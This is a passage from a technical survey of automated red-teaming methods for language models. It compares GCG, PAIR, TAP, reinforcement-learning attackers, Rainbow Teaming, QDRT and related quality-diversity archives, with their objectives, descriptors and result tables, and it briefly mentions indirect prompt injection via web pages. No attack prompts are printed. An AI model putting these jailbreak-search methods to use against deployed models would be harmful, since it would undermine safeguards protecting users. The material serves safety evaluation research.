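GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, attaches a string of tokens to one harmful request and repeatedly changes the string to maximise the probability that the target model begins its response by agreeing. It uses the model's gradients to choose the changes, so it needs access to the model's weights. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, consider such attacks useful for learning the limits of a model's robustness,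 but unlike anything a real user would send. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that small alterations to the text can make the strings fail.

PAIR and TAP, also from 2023, need only the target's responses. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt for one stated goal and revises it based on the target's response. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries several revisions in each round and drops the unpromising ones. Both maximise a judge's score for that single goal and produce readable prompts.

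Reinforcement learning, the method of Perez and colleagues, changes the attacker model itself. The usual objective is

maximise over π: E[R(y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the attacker, a probability distribution over prompts, and R(y) is the judge's score for the target's response y, so E[R(y)] is the expected harm. The second term penalizes the attacker for drifting from π_ref, the attacker before training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the attacker might drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

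For comparison, the MAP-Elites objective for each cell c is

maximise over x: f(x), among prompts x for which d(x) falls in c

### Why one repeated attack can be enough

Suppose first that β is zero. The expected harm is an average over all the prompts the attacker writes, and an average can't exceed its largest value. An attacker that always writes its best prompt therefore reaches the maximum, and learning a second prompt that works equally well wouldn't raise the expected harm.

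A weak penalty does little to prevent this. Suppose the untrained attacker writes a certain family of prompts once in a thousand attempts, and those prompts score 0.9 on average. If training makes the attacker write only this family, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.07 and the attacker's reward is still 0.83. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 and the reward falls to 0.21. A strong penalty does discourage repetition, but it also keeps the attacker close to its original way of writing, which may be bad at attacking. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports this trade-off in its experiments.

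The objective's exact solution is known. If R(x) is the expected score of prompt x, the best attacker writes x with a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

If two prompts were equally likely before training and score 0.9 and 0.8, a perfectly trained attacker produces the first 2.7 times as often as the second with β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.01. If their scores are equal, it produces both equally often. Real attackers often don't keep both, so the way training proceeds must be part of the reason. Hong and colleagues conjecture that training reinforces the few successful prompts found early, while nothing in the objective rewards looking for others.

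An archive counts a repeated prompt only once if all the copies land in the same cell. In a nine-cell archive, nine copies of an attack scoring 0.9 then give a QD-score of 0.9, while nine different attacks of that strength, one per cell, give 8.1. In Rainbow Teaming, near-copies can fill many cells unless the similarity filter removes them. The filter discarded about 24% of the mutated prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched it off, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 as the search began to reuse its most effective prompts across the grid.

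### Three premises behind the archive

The argument for keeping an archive of attacks is that diagnosing a model's weaknesses requires finding different kinds of failure, that a search guided by a single score tends to return variants of one kind, and that stored attacks help to find others.

One working attack is enough to show a developer that a safeguard can be broken, but finding out what to repair takes several different ones, because a model's resistance to one request is weak evidence that it will resist another. In an example from Beutel and colleagues, a model asked how to hijack a car and how to launder money may refuse one request and answer the other. The results in Ruby Teaming are consistent with this, with success rates ranging from 0% to 90% across risk categories.

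The evidence for collapse onto one kind of attack is strongest for reinforcement learning. Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. When the reward included only a harm score and a length penalty, the attacker succeeded 96% of the time, but its diversity was 0.02. This measure is based on the distance between the prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and identical prompts score 0. Without this training, the same attacker had a diversity of 0.24 and succeeded 1% of the time. The experiment by Perez and colleagues, in which 78% of questions shared a word, is a second clear case from a different laboratory.

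PAIR, TAP and GCG return attacks of one kind because the user gives them one goal. This is not a failure of the search, so "collapse" is the wrong word for it.

Of the three premises, Samvelyan and colleagues most directly tested the third, that stored attacks are useful stepping stones. They ran two reduced versions of Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2-chat 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote every candidate from scratch, first for the risk category and then for the attack style. The other mutated elites but kept each candidate in its parent's cell, so each cell was searched in isolation. The full method ended with a higher attack success rate than either, so both reusing past prompts and moving them between cells helped.

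A similar test on trivia questions gives exact numbers:

| | Mean quality score | Coverage | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Every question written from scratch | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A successful question scored 1 here, and a failed placeholder scored 0.1. If the mean covers only the filled cells, about 90% of Rainbow Teaming's stored questions were successes, compared with 77% for the version without stepping stones. Multiplying these shares by coverage gives successful questions in about 87% of all cells for Rainbow Teaming and 69% for the version without stepping stones. The cells that the latter left empty were mostly for short questions.

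Reusing attacks clearly made a difference, though writing new ones from scratch did surprisingly well. Both experiments measure success across a whole archive, so they don't show that stepping stones would lead to a stronger single attack than an optimiser could find.

### When variety helps to find the single best solution

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) answered that narrower question in theory in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on problems where only the best solution counts. The ordinary algorithm had as many places in its population as MAP-Elites had cells, and it used the same mutations, so the two differed only in how solutions compete. The ordinary algorithm has no cells, so a new solution replaces the worst member of the whole population if it is better than that member.

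A small version of their main example shows the effect. It has 27 points in two groups, one of 10 and one of 17, and 170 lines connect every point in one group to every point in the other. The task is to choose at most 10 points that touch as many lines as possible. The best choice is the whole group of 10, which touches all 170.

Choosing ten points from the larger group is a local optimum that touches only 100 lines. Replacing one or two of them with points from the smaller group lowers the number to 98, replacing three brings it back to 100, and replacing four raises it to 104. A search that holds only such choices has to replace four points in a single mutation to improve.

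MAP-Elites avoids the trap if its only axis is the number of points chosen. The best single point comes from the smaller group, because it touches 17 lines rather than 10. The best pair is two points from that group, and so on up to ten. The search can therefore reach the best solution by adding one point at a time, moving to the next cell with each addition. The ordinary algorithm may have discarded those small sets, since three points from the smaller group touch fewer lines than ten from the larger one.

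Qian and colleagues prove that MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value on the general class of such problems, where each added item helps less the more items have already been chosen. The expected number of evaluations is at most of the order n²(log n + k), where n is the number of items and k is the number one may choose. On some instances, the ordinary algorithm needs an expected number of evaluations that grows exponentially with n to get much beyond half of the best value. They prove a similar gap for set cover, the problem of choosing sets that together contain every element at the lowest total weight.

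The exponential running time is an average. It comes from starts in which copies of the trap take over the population. These starts are exponentially rare, but escaping from them takes so long that they dominate the average, so the theorem doesn't show that a typical run gets stuck.

The theorem's result also depends on the axis. The number of chosen points happens to order the cells into a path towards the solution, and nobody has shown that risk categories and attack styles form such a path for prompts. The theorem establishes that keeping varied solutions can help even someone who wants only the best one, but not how often this will happen in red-teaming.

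Other theoretical work treats variety as part of the goal. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes the time to find the best solution overall, the time to fill every cell, and the time to find the best solution in every cell. A search can do one of these quickly and another slowly. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites efficiently finds the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, a task that requires many solutions.

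### Rainbow Teaming against PAIR

Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts, ten for each behaviour. PAIR produced 2,000, using the same language model to write them. They tried each prompt four times on the target model and counted it as a success if any response was harmful.

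| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by Llama Guard | 14, over 11 behaviours | 66, over 41 behaviours |
| Successes by the benchmark's classifier | 1, over 1 behaviour | 8, over 7 behaviours |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming came out ahead under both judges, but it broke the model's defences on 41% of the behaviours according to Llama Guard and only 7% according to the benchmark's own classifier. By that classifier, a better-performing version of PAIR, which used a different attacker model (Mixtral), succeeded on four behaviours, compared with seven for Rainbow Teaming.

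The table compares two finished collections of prompts, so it can't show which method makes better use of a query. PAIR's 2,000 prompts are all it wrote, while Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 are only those it kept after its search. With the batch size of 64 used in this experiment, Rainbow Teaming writes more than 2,000 candidates in 32 iterations, and the team's main experiment ran for 2,000 iterations.

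### Restarting an optimiser for many goals

A tester can run PAIR once for each of a hundred goals, as the JailbreakBench comparison did. Samvelyan and colleagues object that somebody has to write the goals, so the human effort grows with the number of prompts. That was a fair objection to PAIR in 2023, but a language model can write goals too. Beutel and colleagues asked one for 200 goals at a time and received a wide variety.

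A better argument for MAP-Elites over restarting a single-attack search is that separate runs can't build on each other's results. The version of Rainbow Teaming that kept every mutation inside one cell was, in effect, a set of restarted searches, and it did worse. But the advantage may be small, and it doesn't hold for every model. In the equal-budget comparison by Munshi and colleagues, PAIR nearly matched MAP-Elites in coverage on one model and beat it on another.

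Restarts also cover only what the goals specify. The same attack style could work for a hundred different goals, and PAIR has no mechanism for finding a second style once it has succeeded.

### Rewarding variety without a grid

Methods that reward the attacker for variety are a more serious challenge to the archive. Hong and colleagues borrowed the idea from curiosity-driven exploration, in which a learning system gets a bonus for reaching something new. To the usual objective they added an entropy bonus, which encourages the attacker to be less predictable, and novelty rewards, which fall when a prompt resembles earlier ones in wording (measured by self-BLEU) or meaning (measured by embedding similarity). Repeating a successful attack then earns less reward each time, which removes the incentive to settle on it.

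With a small GPT-2 model as both attacker and target, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied. On instruction-following tasks, it was also more effective. However, Hong and colleagues measured variety by self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same two quantities their method rewards.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that explicitly rewarding novelty doesn't reliably work, because attacker models trained this way still collapse to a few similar prompts or fail to find effective ones. It proposes training the attacker with GFlowNets, a method that makes the probability of each output proportional to its reward, and then smoothing the result in a second training phase. Two equally effective prompts should then appear equally often.

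A GFlowNet's samples can still be repetitive. Suppose a hundred prompts work equally well, but 99 are variants of one trick and the last uses a different trick. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would sample the first trick 99% of the time. A MAP-Elites archive whose axes separated the two tricks would keep each in its own cell.

Beutel and colleagues instead start by having a language model generate many attack goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. They then train the attacker on all the goals, partly rewarding it for staying close to an example written for each one. In the full method, the attacker makes several attempts per goal and gets a higher reward if a new attempt differs in style from its previous ones. To measure style separately, they remove the part of each prompt's embedding that encodes the goal. They multiply the rewards so that the attacker can't make up for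 repetition by being more harmful.

Against GPT-4 Turbo, the averages over three training runs were:

| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
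| The same, with a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The last three rows show that an attacker can be both varied and effective without a grid. Curiosity rewards gave an unstable result, with a spread of 42 percentage points around the 69%, and Beutel and colleagues found the prompts fairly uniform when they read them.

Their own method had a different weakness, because the attackers mostly learned to draw any harmful response instead of achieving the particular goals assigned to them. The attacks achieved those goals 15% of the time in the version with a single attempt and only 3% of the time in those with several. This problem didn't arise in a second experiment, on indirect prompt injection, where the attack hides instructions in a web page or other outside text that the model reads. The only test of success there was the question attached to the goal, and the attackers passed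 it 32% to 42% of the time.

These results show that a search can find varied attacks without an archive. The archive's remaining advantage is that it labels each kind of attack. A diversity score of 0.14 doesn't show whether the attacker ever tried emotional manipulation in a request about fraud, while an archive has a cell for that combination. But someone has to choose the archive's axes in advance, and Beutel and colleagues consider this extra curation a disadvantage of Rainbow Teaming.

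### QDRT trains attackers on the archive

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by training several attacker models and using an archive both to reward them and to store their training data. Three of the researchers also wrote the theoretical paper on MAP-Elites and optimisation.

The archive has 154 cells, from the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3 and 11 attack styles. Ten of the styles come from Rainbow Teaming, and the eleventh is a plain request with no disguise. At each step an attacker receives one cell (c, s), a risk category and a style, and writes a prompt x for it. Its reward is

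r(c, s, x) = E[p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)]

The three factors are the judges' probabilities that the exchange belongs to category c, that the prompt has style s, and that the response y is unsafe. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. An attack that is certain to produce an unsafe response but has the wrong style gets a reward near zero, so one trick can't score well in every cell.

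Each cell of the archive holds a set of prompts rather than one elite. When the set is full, a new prompt must be more harmful than the least harmful one to replace it. The judges determine the cell from the finished prompt and response, as in the original MAP-Elites, so a prompt that misses its intended cell still ends up in the correct one if the judges are right. Attackers train on both new prompts and prompts from the archive.

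Four small GPT-2 models act as attackers, and each is responsible for some of the attack styles. After every 400 training steps, the system redistributes the styles. The attackers take turns, and each receives the remaining style it produces most often. The system trains the attackers with a GFlowNet, though other algorithms would also work.

Wang and colleagues first experimented on three small targets (GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B), adding the components one at a time. Several attackers with an ordinary GFlowNet objective did better than a single one. Storing their prompts in the archive raised QD-score and coverage further, as did the reward for hitting the assigned cell. The full system, which added redistribution, did best.

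The main experiment used larger targets and averaged five runs. Each entry gives the QD-score, which can't exceed 154, and the coverage:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | 52.2, 60% | 51.9, 69% | 80.0, 73% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
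| GFlowNet | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

The paper's headline result is that QDRT outperformed the GFlowNet, the second-best trained attacker, by an average of 26% in QD-score and 28% in coverage. These are relative gains, and coverage rose by 18 to 23 percentage points.

Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average score of an elite. For QDRT this is about 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 on the three targets, and for the GFlowNet about 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82. The two methods' elites were about equally strong, so almost all of QDRT's advantage in QD-score comes from filling more cells.

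In the table, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the starting attacker's QD-score on every target and lowered its coverage by 2 to 11 points. The theory predicts a drop in coverage, but collapse to one repeated attack would have caused a much larger one. Coverage is a lenient test, however, because a single prompt fills a cell even if the attacker almost never writes that kind again.

Rainbow Teaming's coverage was low, and on two of the targets it fell below that of reinforcement learning without an archive, but the comparison was uneven. Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from public datasets that covered 11% to 13% of the cells. The trained attackers' starting data, which Wang and colleagues had first improved with PAIR, covered 32% to 37%. A judge also assigned prompts to cells afterwards, so a prompt that Rainbow Teaming wrote for one cell didn't count towards it if the judge decided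 the prompt was of another kind.

### Scoring by the measure one trains on

QDRT trains its attackers to fill a particular grid, and Wang and colleagues then measure how well they fill it. The GFlowNet never received a reward for hitting particular cells, so some of QDRT's lead must come from training on the same grid used in the test. Training this way makes sense for a tester who wants those 154 combinations, but the lead may not carry over to another definition of variety.

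Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model not used in training, relabel the attack styles, and then recalculated the QD-scores. QDRT's scores fell slightly, to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, but the GFlowNet's fell too, and QDRT's average lead grew from 26% to about 29%. QDRT had evidently not just learned the quirks of one style judge.

However, the check kept the original harm scores and used the same list of styles. A stronger test would sort every method's prompts using a list that no method had trained on, but Wang and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work. The same doubt applies to the results of Hong and colleagues and of Beutel and colleagues, whose attackers were most varied in style when rewarded for style and most varied overall when rewarded for overall variety.

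Transfer to other models is a somewhat more independent test, because the attackers were not trained against them. QDRT also got the best results on five unseen models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, using prompts evolved against Gemma-2-9B. But this test again measured QD-score and coverage on the same kind of grid.

### The cost of spreading the budget

If MAP-Elites splits 10,000 queries evenly across 100 cells, each cell gets 100, whereas an optimiser can use all 10,000 on one goal. If the worst failure takes a long chain of refinements to reach, MAP-Elites may never find it, and the highest score in its archive will make the model look safer than it is.

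How much spreading queries across cells lowers the highest score depends on the target model. Wang and colleagues didn't compare highest scores because a single success brings the maximum close to 1, and at least one attack commonly succeeds. Against such models, spreading the queries makes little difference to the maximum. Against a model that resists nearly everything, a hundred queries in each cell may all fail where a concentrated search would have succeeded. Queries in one cell may serve as stepping stones to attacks in another, which can offset part of this disadvantage, but Mouret and Clune's soft-robot experiment shows that stepping stones don't always lead to a better best solution.

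### Choosing a search

An optimiser such as PAIR or TAP suits a narrow question, such as whether a model can be made to give one specific kind of dangerous instruction or whether a fix has closed a known gap. Samvelyan and colleagues concede that Rainbow Teaming needs far more computing power than simpler attacks and is less likely to produce a prompt for one specific behaviour. GCG suits a developer who has the model's weights and wants to test the limits of its defences, even with prompts that a person might never write.

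An archive makes more sense when the tester doesn't know where the failures are but can list the kinds worth checking. It also suits collecting varied training data. If nobody can write a sensible list, the tester can instead train an attacker with a novelty reward or as a GFlowNet. Neither method needs a list, but without one the tester can't tell which kinds of failure are missing. The trained attacker can also keep producing new prompts after the search ends.

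The two kinds of search combine well. PAIR improved the seed data for QDRT's attackers. A tester could also fill an archive first, then use the remaining queries to run an optimiser on the cells where a failure would do the most damage.

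## Behaviour descriptors and the archive they define

Before a search begins, somebody has to choose a behaviour descriptor, the rule that determines which differences between attacks count. If the descriptor uses risk category and attack style, the archive keeps a weak role-play prompt alongside a much stronger one that uses misspellings. When a French prompt and an English prompt share the same risk category and style, the archive keeps only the stronger one.

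### From a prompt to a cell

For prompts, Samvelyan and colleagues give the descriptor one coordinate for each axis of the archive. If there are K axes, the cell of a prompt x is

cell(x) = (b₁(d₁(x)), …, b_K(d_K(x)))

where d_k(x) is the feature that axis k describes, and b_k assigns it to one of that axis's n_k values.

The archive has n₁ × n₂ × … × n_K cells, so each added axis multiplies its size. Adding a third axis with ten values to a 10 by 10 archive increases it from 100 cells to 1,000, which leaves a tenth as many queries per cell if the total number of queries is fixed. Designers therefore have to leave out most of the features they could describe.

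Some features describe the target model's response y rather than the prompt x, so the descriptor is d(x, y). A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one prompt can land in different cells.

### Describing prompts, responses or actions

Attack style and length are features of the prompt, so the search can determine them before the target answers, and they don't depend on which model is being tested. However, they describe the attempt rather than the failure. A prompt about fraud may draw a harmful answer on another subject, as evidently happened often in the Ferret experiments, and the archive would still list it as a fraud failure.

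A descriptor based on the response avoids this. In QDRT, for example, Wang and colleagues take the risk category from the target's response and only the attack style from the prompt. But a refusal contains no harm to classify, so the classifier must rely mostly on the prompt. Response features also tie the archive to one target and one judge, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* points out.

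When the target is an agent, a descriptor can use the actions it takes. *T-MAP* keeps the usual grid of risks and styles, but warns that an attacker could fill most of it by applying different styles to the same sequence of tool calls. It therefore counts distinct successful sequences separately.

Its results suggest that the warning applies to its own archives. On average, 57.8% of the 64 cells (about 37) held an attack that completed the harm, but the search found only 21.8 distinct successful tool sequences, so at least 15 cells must have repeated another cell's sequence. The sequence is also a rough descriptor, because the same tools in the same order can be used to send a threat or leak a password.

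### Categories and numbers

A category axis lists named values, such as role play and slang. The names make the archive easy to read, but one prompt may fit several of them. QDRT's style judge must choose exactly one of eleven styles, so the label for a prompt that mixes styles leaves some of them out. One of the two worked examples in the judge's instructions combines role play with an appeal to sympathy, and the correct answer is role play, even though emotional manipulation is also on the list.

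A numerical axis divides a measured quantity into intervals, or bins. For prompts that elicit insecure code or help with cyberattacks, Samvelyan and colleagues combined ten tactics from MITRE's public catalogue of cyberattacks with prompt length, divided into ten equal bins. Length is easy to measure exactly, but the bin edges are arbitrary. If each bin is 100 characters wide, prompts of 199 and 201 characters count as different kinds of attack, while prompts of 101 and 199 characters compete for one cell. Changing the bin width also changes how many cells the same prompts fill.

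### Prescribed and measured cells

Rainbow Teaming and T-MAP prescribe each candidate's cell in advance, whereas QDRT measures it from the finished prompt and the response.

Prescribed cells allow prompts to be mislabelled, and competition between prompts makes this worse. Suppose the cell for hate speech with misspellings holds a correctly labelled attack that scores 0.4. The mutator is asked to adapt a strong role-play prompt about fraud to this cell, but returns it almost unchanged. That prompt scores 0.9 and replaces the correctly labelled one. Rainbow Teaming's judge can't detect the wrong style because it compares only the two responses. The mutator's failures are therefore most likely to survive when they keep the wording of a strong attack.

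Measured cells have a similar problem if the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a judge mistakes role play for emotional manipulation 2% of the time, and the search produces 200 strong role-play prompts about fraud. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one prompt lands in the wrong cell is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If emotional manipulation hardly works on this target, the misclassified prompt will probably outscore all the genuine ones and become the elite, which makes the cell's label wrong.

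Measuring also leaves cells empty when the mutator rarely writes the prompts that belong in them. The two approaches work well together because the search can prescribe a cell for the mutator to target and then check the result. Ferret's category filter does this for the risk axis.

Prompts can also be built from labelled parts. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves short lists of components instead of texts. Each list names a primary strategy, an optional secondary strategy, an encoding (a way of disguising the letters of the text) and a persona, and a program assembles the prompt from templates. The primary strategy and the encoding are read directly from the list, so no classifier can mislabel them. But the search can only combine parts that are already in the program.

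Even an exact label can mislead a reader. One of Mitra's strategies is called multi-turn, but the target receives a single message framed as part of a longer conversation. The cell therefore contains no evidence about real multi-turn conversations.

### Who draws up the axes

In most red-teaming archives, a person writes at least one of the lists. Samvelyan and colleagues handcrafted the examples of each attack style that the mutator receives. Mitra based six strategies on attack patterns commonly reported in earlier papers. Such lists are easy to understand, but they mostly cover known attacks.

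A designer can also borrow a harm taxonomy, a list of harms written for another purpose. Wang and colleagues use the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3, which makes their results easier to relate to other work with that classifier. But a harm outside these categories has no cell in the archive, and because Llama Guard 3 also supplies the harm score, such a harm may not raise the score either.

The third possibility is to learn the axes from data. AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced in 2019 for robots, does this with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. The data record what a robot did, and the numbers become the solution's position in the archive. As the search finds new behaviours, AURORA retrains the network and recalculates the positions of the stored solutions. Nobody has to name the kinds of behaviour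 in advance, but the network may learn differences that don't matter. Applied to prompts, it might separate long texts from short ones and place two very different attack strategies side by side.

### Failures without an axis

The archive may not reveal a weakness that none of its axes describes. The search may never produce a prompt that triggers the weakness. If it does, the prompt goes into a cell whose label doesn't mention the weakness, and a stronger attack of another kind may later replace it.

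In Mitra's experiments, all the attacks request the same unspecified harmful thing, a placeholder used to avoid dangerous content. The archive can't show whether a model refuses requests about fraud but complies with requests about weapons, because the search never tries either.

A less visible weakness is that the archive has no axis for an attack's secondary strategy. One of the most successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, combined multi-turn framing with role play, but it appears in the archive only under multi-turn. Mitra's summary for the same model marks role play as refused because it includes only attacks in which role play was the primary strategy. A reader could conclude that role play doesn't matter for this model, although it may have contributed to one of the best attacks.

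Broad categories hide weaknesses too. The taxonomy that Wang and colleagues use puts fraud, theft, drug offences, weapons offences and hacking in one category, non-violent crimes, while defamation has its own. When they compare methods, they keep one prompt per cell. If a role-play attack about fraud scores 0.9 and one about hacking scores 0.8, only the fraud prompt remains. Rainbow Teaming's list separates fraud from cybercrime, so an archive based on it would keep both. A developer who had only the first archive wouldn't learn about the hacking weakness.

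### One attack in many cells

The opposite problem is that one attack can fill many cells. Categories often overlap. For example, a request for help with fraud is also a request for help planning a crime. Near-copies of one prompt may then fill both cells, and a search that rewards only harm does not favour replacing them with more varied prompts.

Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter is meant to prevent this. It rejects a candidate whose overlap with its parent reaches 0.6 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times with the filter and three times without it, against Llama 2-chat 7B. Besides the rise in self-BLEU already mentioned, three other measures showed more repetition without the filter:

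| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Longest shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio is the easiest to interpret. An ordinary compression program shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. It reduced the filtered archive to about a third of its size and the unfiltered one to less than a sixth.

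Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the repetition to categories that aren't mutually exclusive, in which case the copied prompt belongs in both cells. Because the search prescribes each prompt's cell, another possibility is that the mutator failed to make the required change and one of the labels is wrong. The measures of repetition can't distinguish these explanations, but reading a sample of the prompts could.

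Repetition isn't always a defect. Samvelyan and colleagues note that an unfiltered search can reveal a failure that doesn't depend on the category. A trick that works for all ten kinds of harm is important, and probably more urgent to fix than a trick that works for only one, but a report should count it as a single discovery.

The filter compares a candidate only with its parent, so two children of one prompt can resemble each other and still enter different cells. It also compares only wording, so a reworded version of the same attack passes. Wang and colleagues say that an attack style is usually easy to transfer from one risk category to another. If so, the ten role-play cells of an archive may hold much the same attack applied to ten subjects, even when the texts share few words.

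### Axes that depend on each other

A grid has a cell for every combination of values on its axes, including combinations that can't occur, so much of it can stay empty. Mitra's archive, for example, has six strategies, six encodings and six length bins, or 216 cells, and the search filled 36 of them.

The budget doesn't obviously explain the empty cells. Three of the four targets received 900 prompts each (30 generations of 30), more than four per cell, and the archives stopped growing around generation 20.

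A likelier explanation is that length depends on the other two axes. Every prompt contains the same placeholder request. The strategy determines the main template around it, and each encoding leaves the length of a text unchanged or alters it in a predictable way. In the extreme case, length is a function of the other two:

length bin = g(strategy, encoding)

Only 6 × 6 = 36 cells would then be reachable, however long the search ran. The search filled exactly 36, which suggests that each pair of strategy and encoding reached one length bin.

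This is an inference from the matching numbers, and other figures in the paper count against it. If every pair filled one cell, each strategy would account for six of the 36 cells, or 17%. Mitra reports that hypothetical framing appeared in 31% of the filled cells and authority in only 9%. If these shares refer to the same 36 cells, authority filled about three, so some of its pairs are missing. Hypothetical framing filled about eleven, so it must have reached more than one length bin with some encodings, unless it was only a secondary strategy in some of those cells. Mitra also reports "10+ unique strategy-encoding combinations per model", which would be an odd description if there were 36. According to the paper, the released files record only the top ten attacks per model, too few to settle the question.

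The exact match may therefore be a coincidence. Length must still depend heavily on the other axes because of how the program builds its prompts, even if secondary strategies and other additions let it vary somewhat. Many of the 180 empty cells may be impossible to fill, in which case they are not evidence that the target resisted attacks.

The strategy and encoding axes also overlap. One of the six strategies is encoding, and one of the six options on the encoding axis is no encoding, so it is unclear what kind of attack belongs in the cell that combines the two.

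### Groups in place of a grid

Grouping prompts by similarity is one way to avoid choosing axes. In *Incremental Speciation*, Onkar Shelar and Travis Desell call these groups species, and their search uses them to choose parents. They compared two measures of how different prompts are and two rules for turning those differences into groups.

The first measure uses embeddings from a small model called MiniLM. If cos(p, q) is the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings, their difference is

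(1 − cos(p, q)) / 2

The second uses a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. If P(p → q) is its score for p implying q, the difference is

1 − ½ · [P(p → q) + P(q → p)]

Two prompts are close on this measure only if each seems to imply the other.

The first grouping rule, leader-follower, builds each group around its highest-scoring prompt and adds other prompts that are close enough to that leader. The second, incremental DBSCAN, connects prompts through their neighbours. Suppose prompts A and B differ by 0.08, B and C by 0.08, and A and C by 0.15, with a limit of 0.10. Incremental DBSCAN can put all three in one group because B links the other two, whereas leader-follower, with A as the leader, leaves C out.

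Shelar and Desell first grouped a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. They then ran a search with each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run and the same 50 starting prompts. Llama 3.1 8B acted as both mutator and target, and an OpenAI moderation model scored the responses. The first three columns below describe the fixed collection, and the last gives the median across runs of the average score of the best 50 prompts:

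| Measure and rule | Groups | Share of grouped prompts in the largest | Off-topic prompts | Score in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 356 | 6% | 0.14% | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, incremental DBSCAN | 167 | 14% | 1.7% | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader-follower | 463 | 2% | 6.6% | 0.63 |
| Implication, incremental DBSCAN | 10 | 96% | 80.6% | 0.80 |

With incremental DBSCAN, changing the measure turned 167 mostly coherent groups into ten, one of which contained nearly everything, yet the score stayed at 0.80. With leader-follower, the same change lowered the score by 0.06 and produced no giant group. The measure therefore affected the groups far more clearly than the scores, but its effect on the groups also depended on the clustering rule.

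The differences in score between the rules are also uncertain. The estimated advantage of incremental DBSCAN was 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with implication (−0.004 to 0.32). Both intervals include zero. The rules also differ in which prompts they retain and allow as parents, so the experiment compares whole search systems and can't isolate the effect of grouping.

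The two systems that reached 0.80 differed in how many topics their high-scoring prompts covered, which the score alone doesn't show. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, the version with embeddings had 21 established groups across its ten runs, covering 20 topics. The version with implication had 70 ungrouped prompts in the same range, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from one starting prompt about attacking databases.

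Embeddings don't guarantee good descriptors. When Shelar and Desell raised the distance threshold for incremental DBSCAN from 0.10 to 0.20, the number of groups fell from 167 to 20, and the largest held 96% of all grouped prompts. At 0.30 there was one group. Wang and colleagues argue that when methods admit prompts to a collection based on distance, the right threshold is hard to choose, and texts that are far apart may still use the same attack.

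The check for off-topic prompts also slightly favours embeddings because it relied partly on a second embedding model, along with the prompts' ancestry and a manual review of 1,492 doubtful cases. The gap between 1.7% and 80.6% is too large for this bias to explain. But a group of prompts on one topic may still mix attack styles, so even the best of these groupings corresponds to only one axis of a typical archive.

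### Hand-made and learned axes

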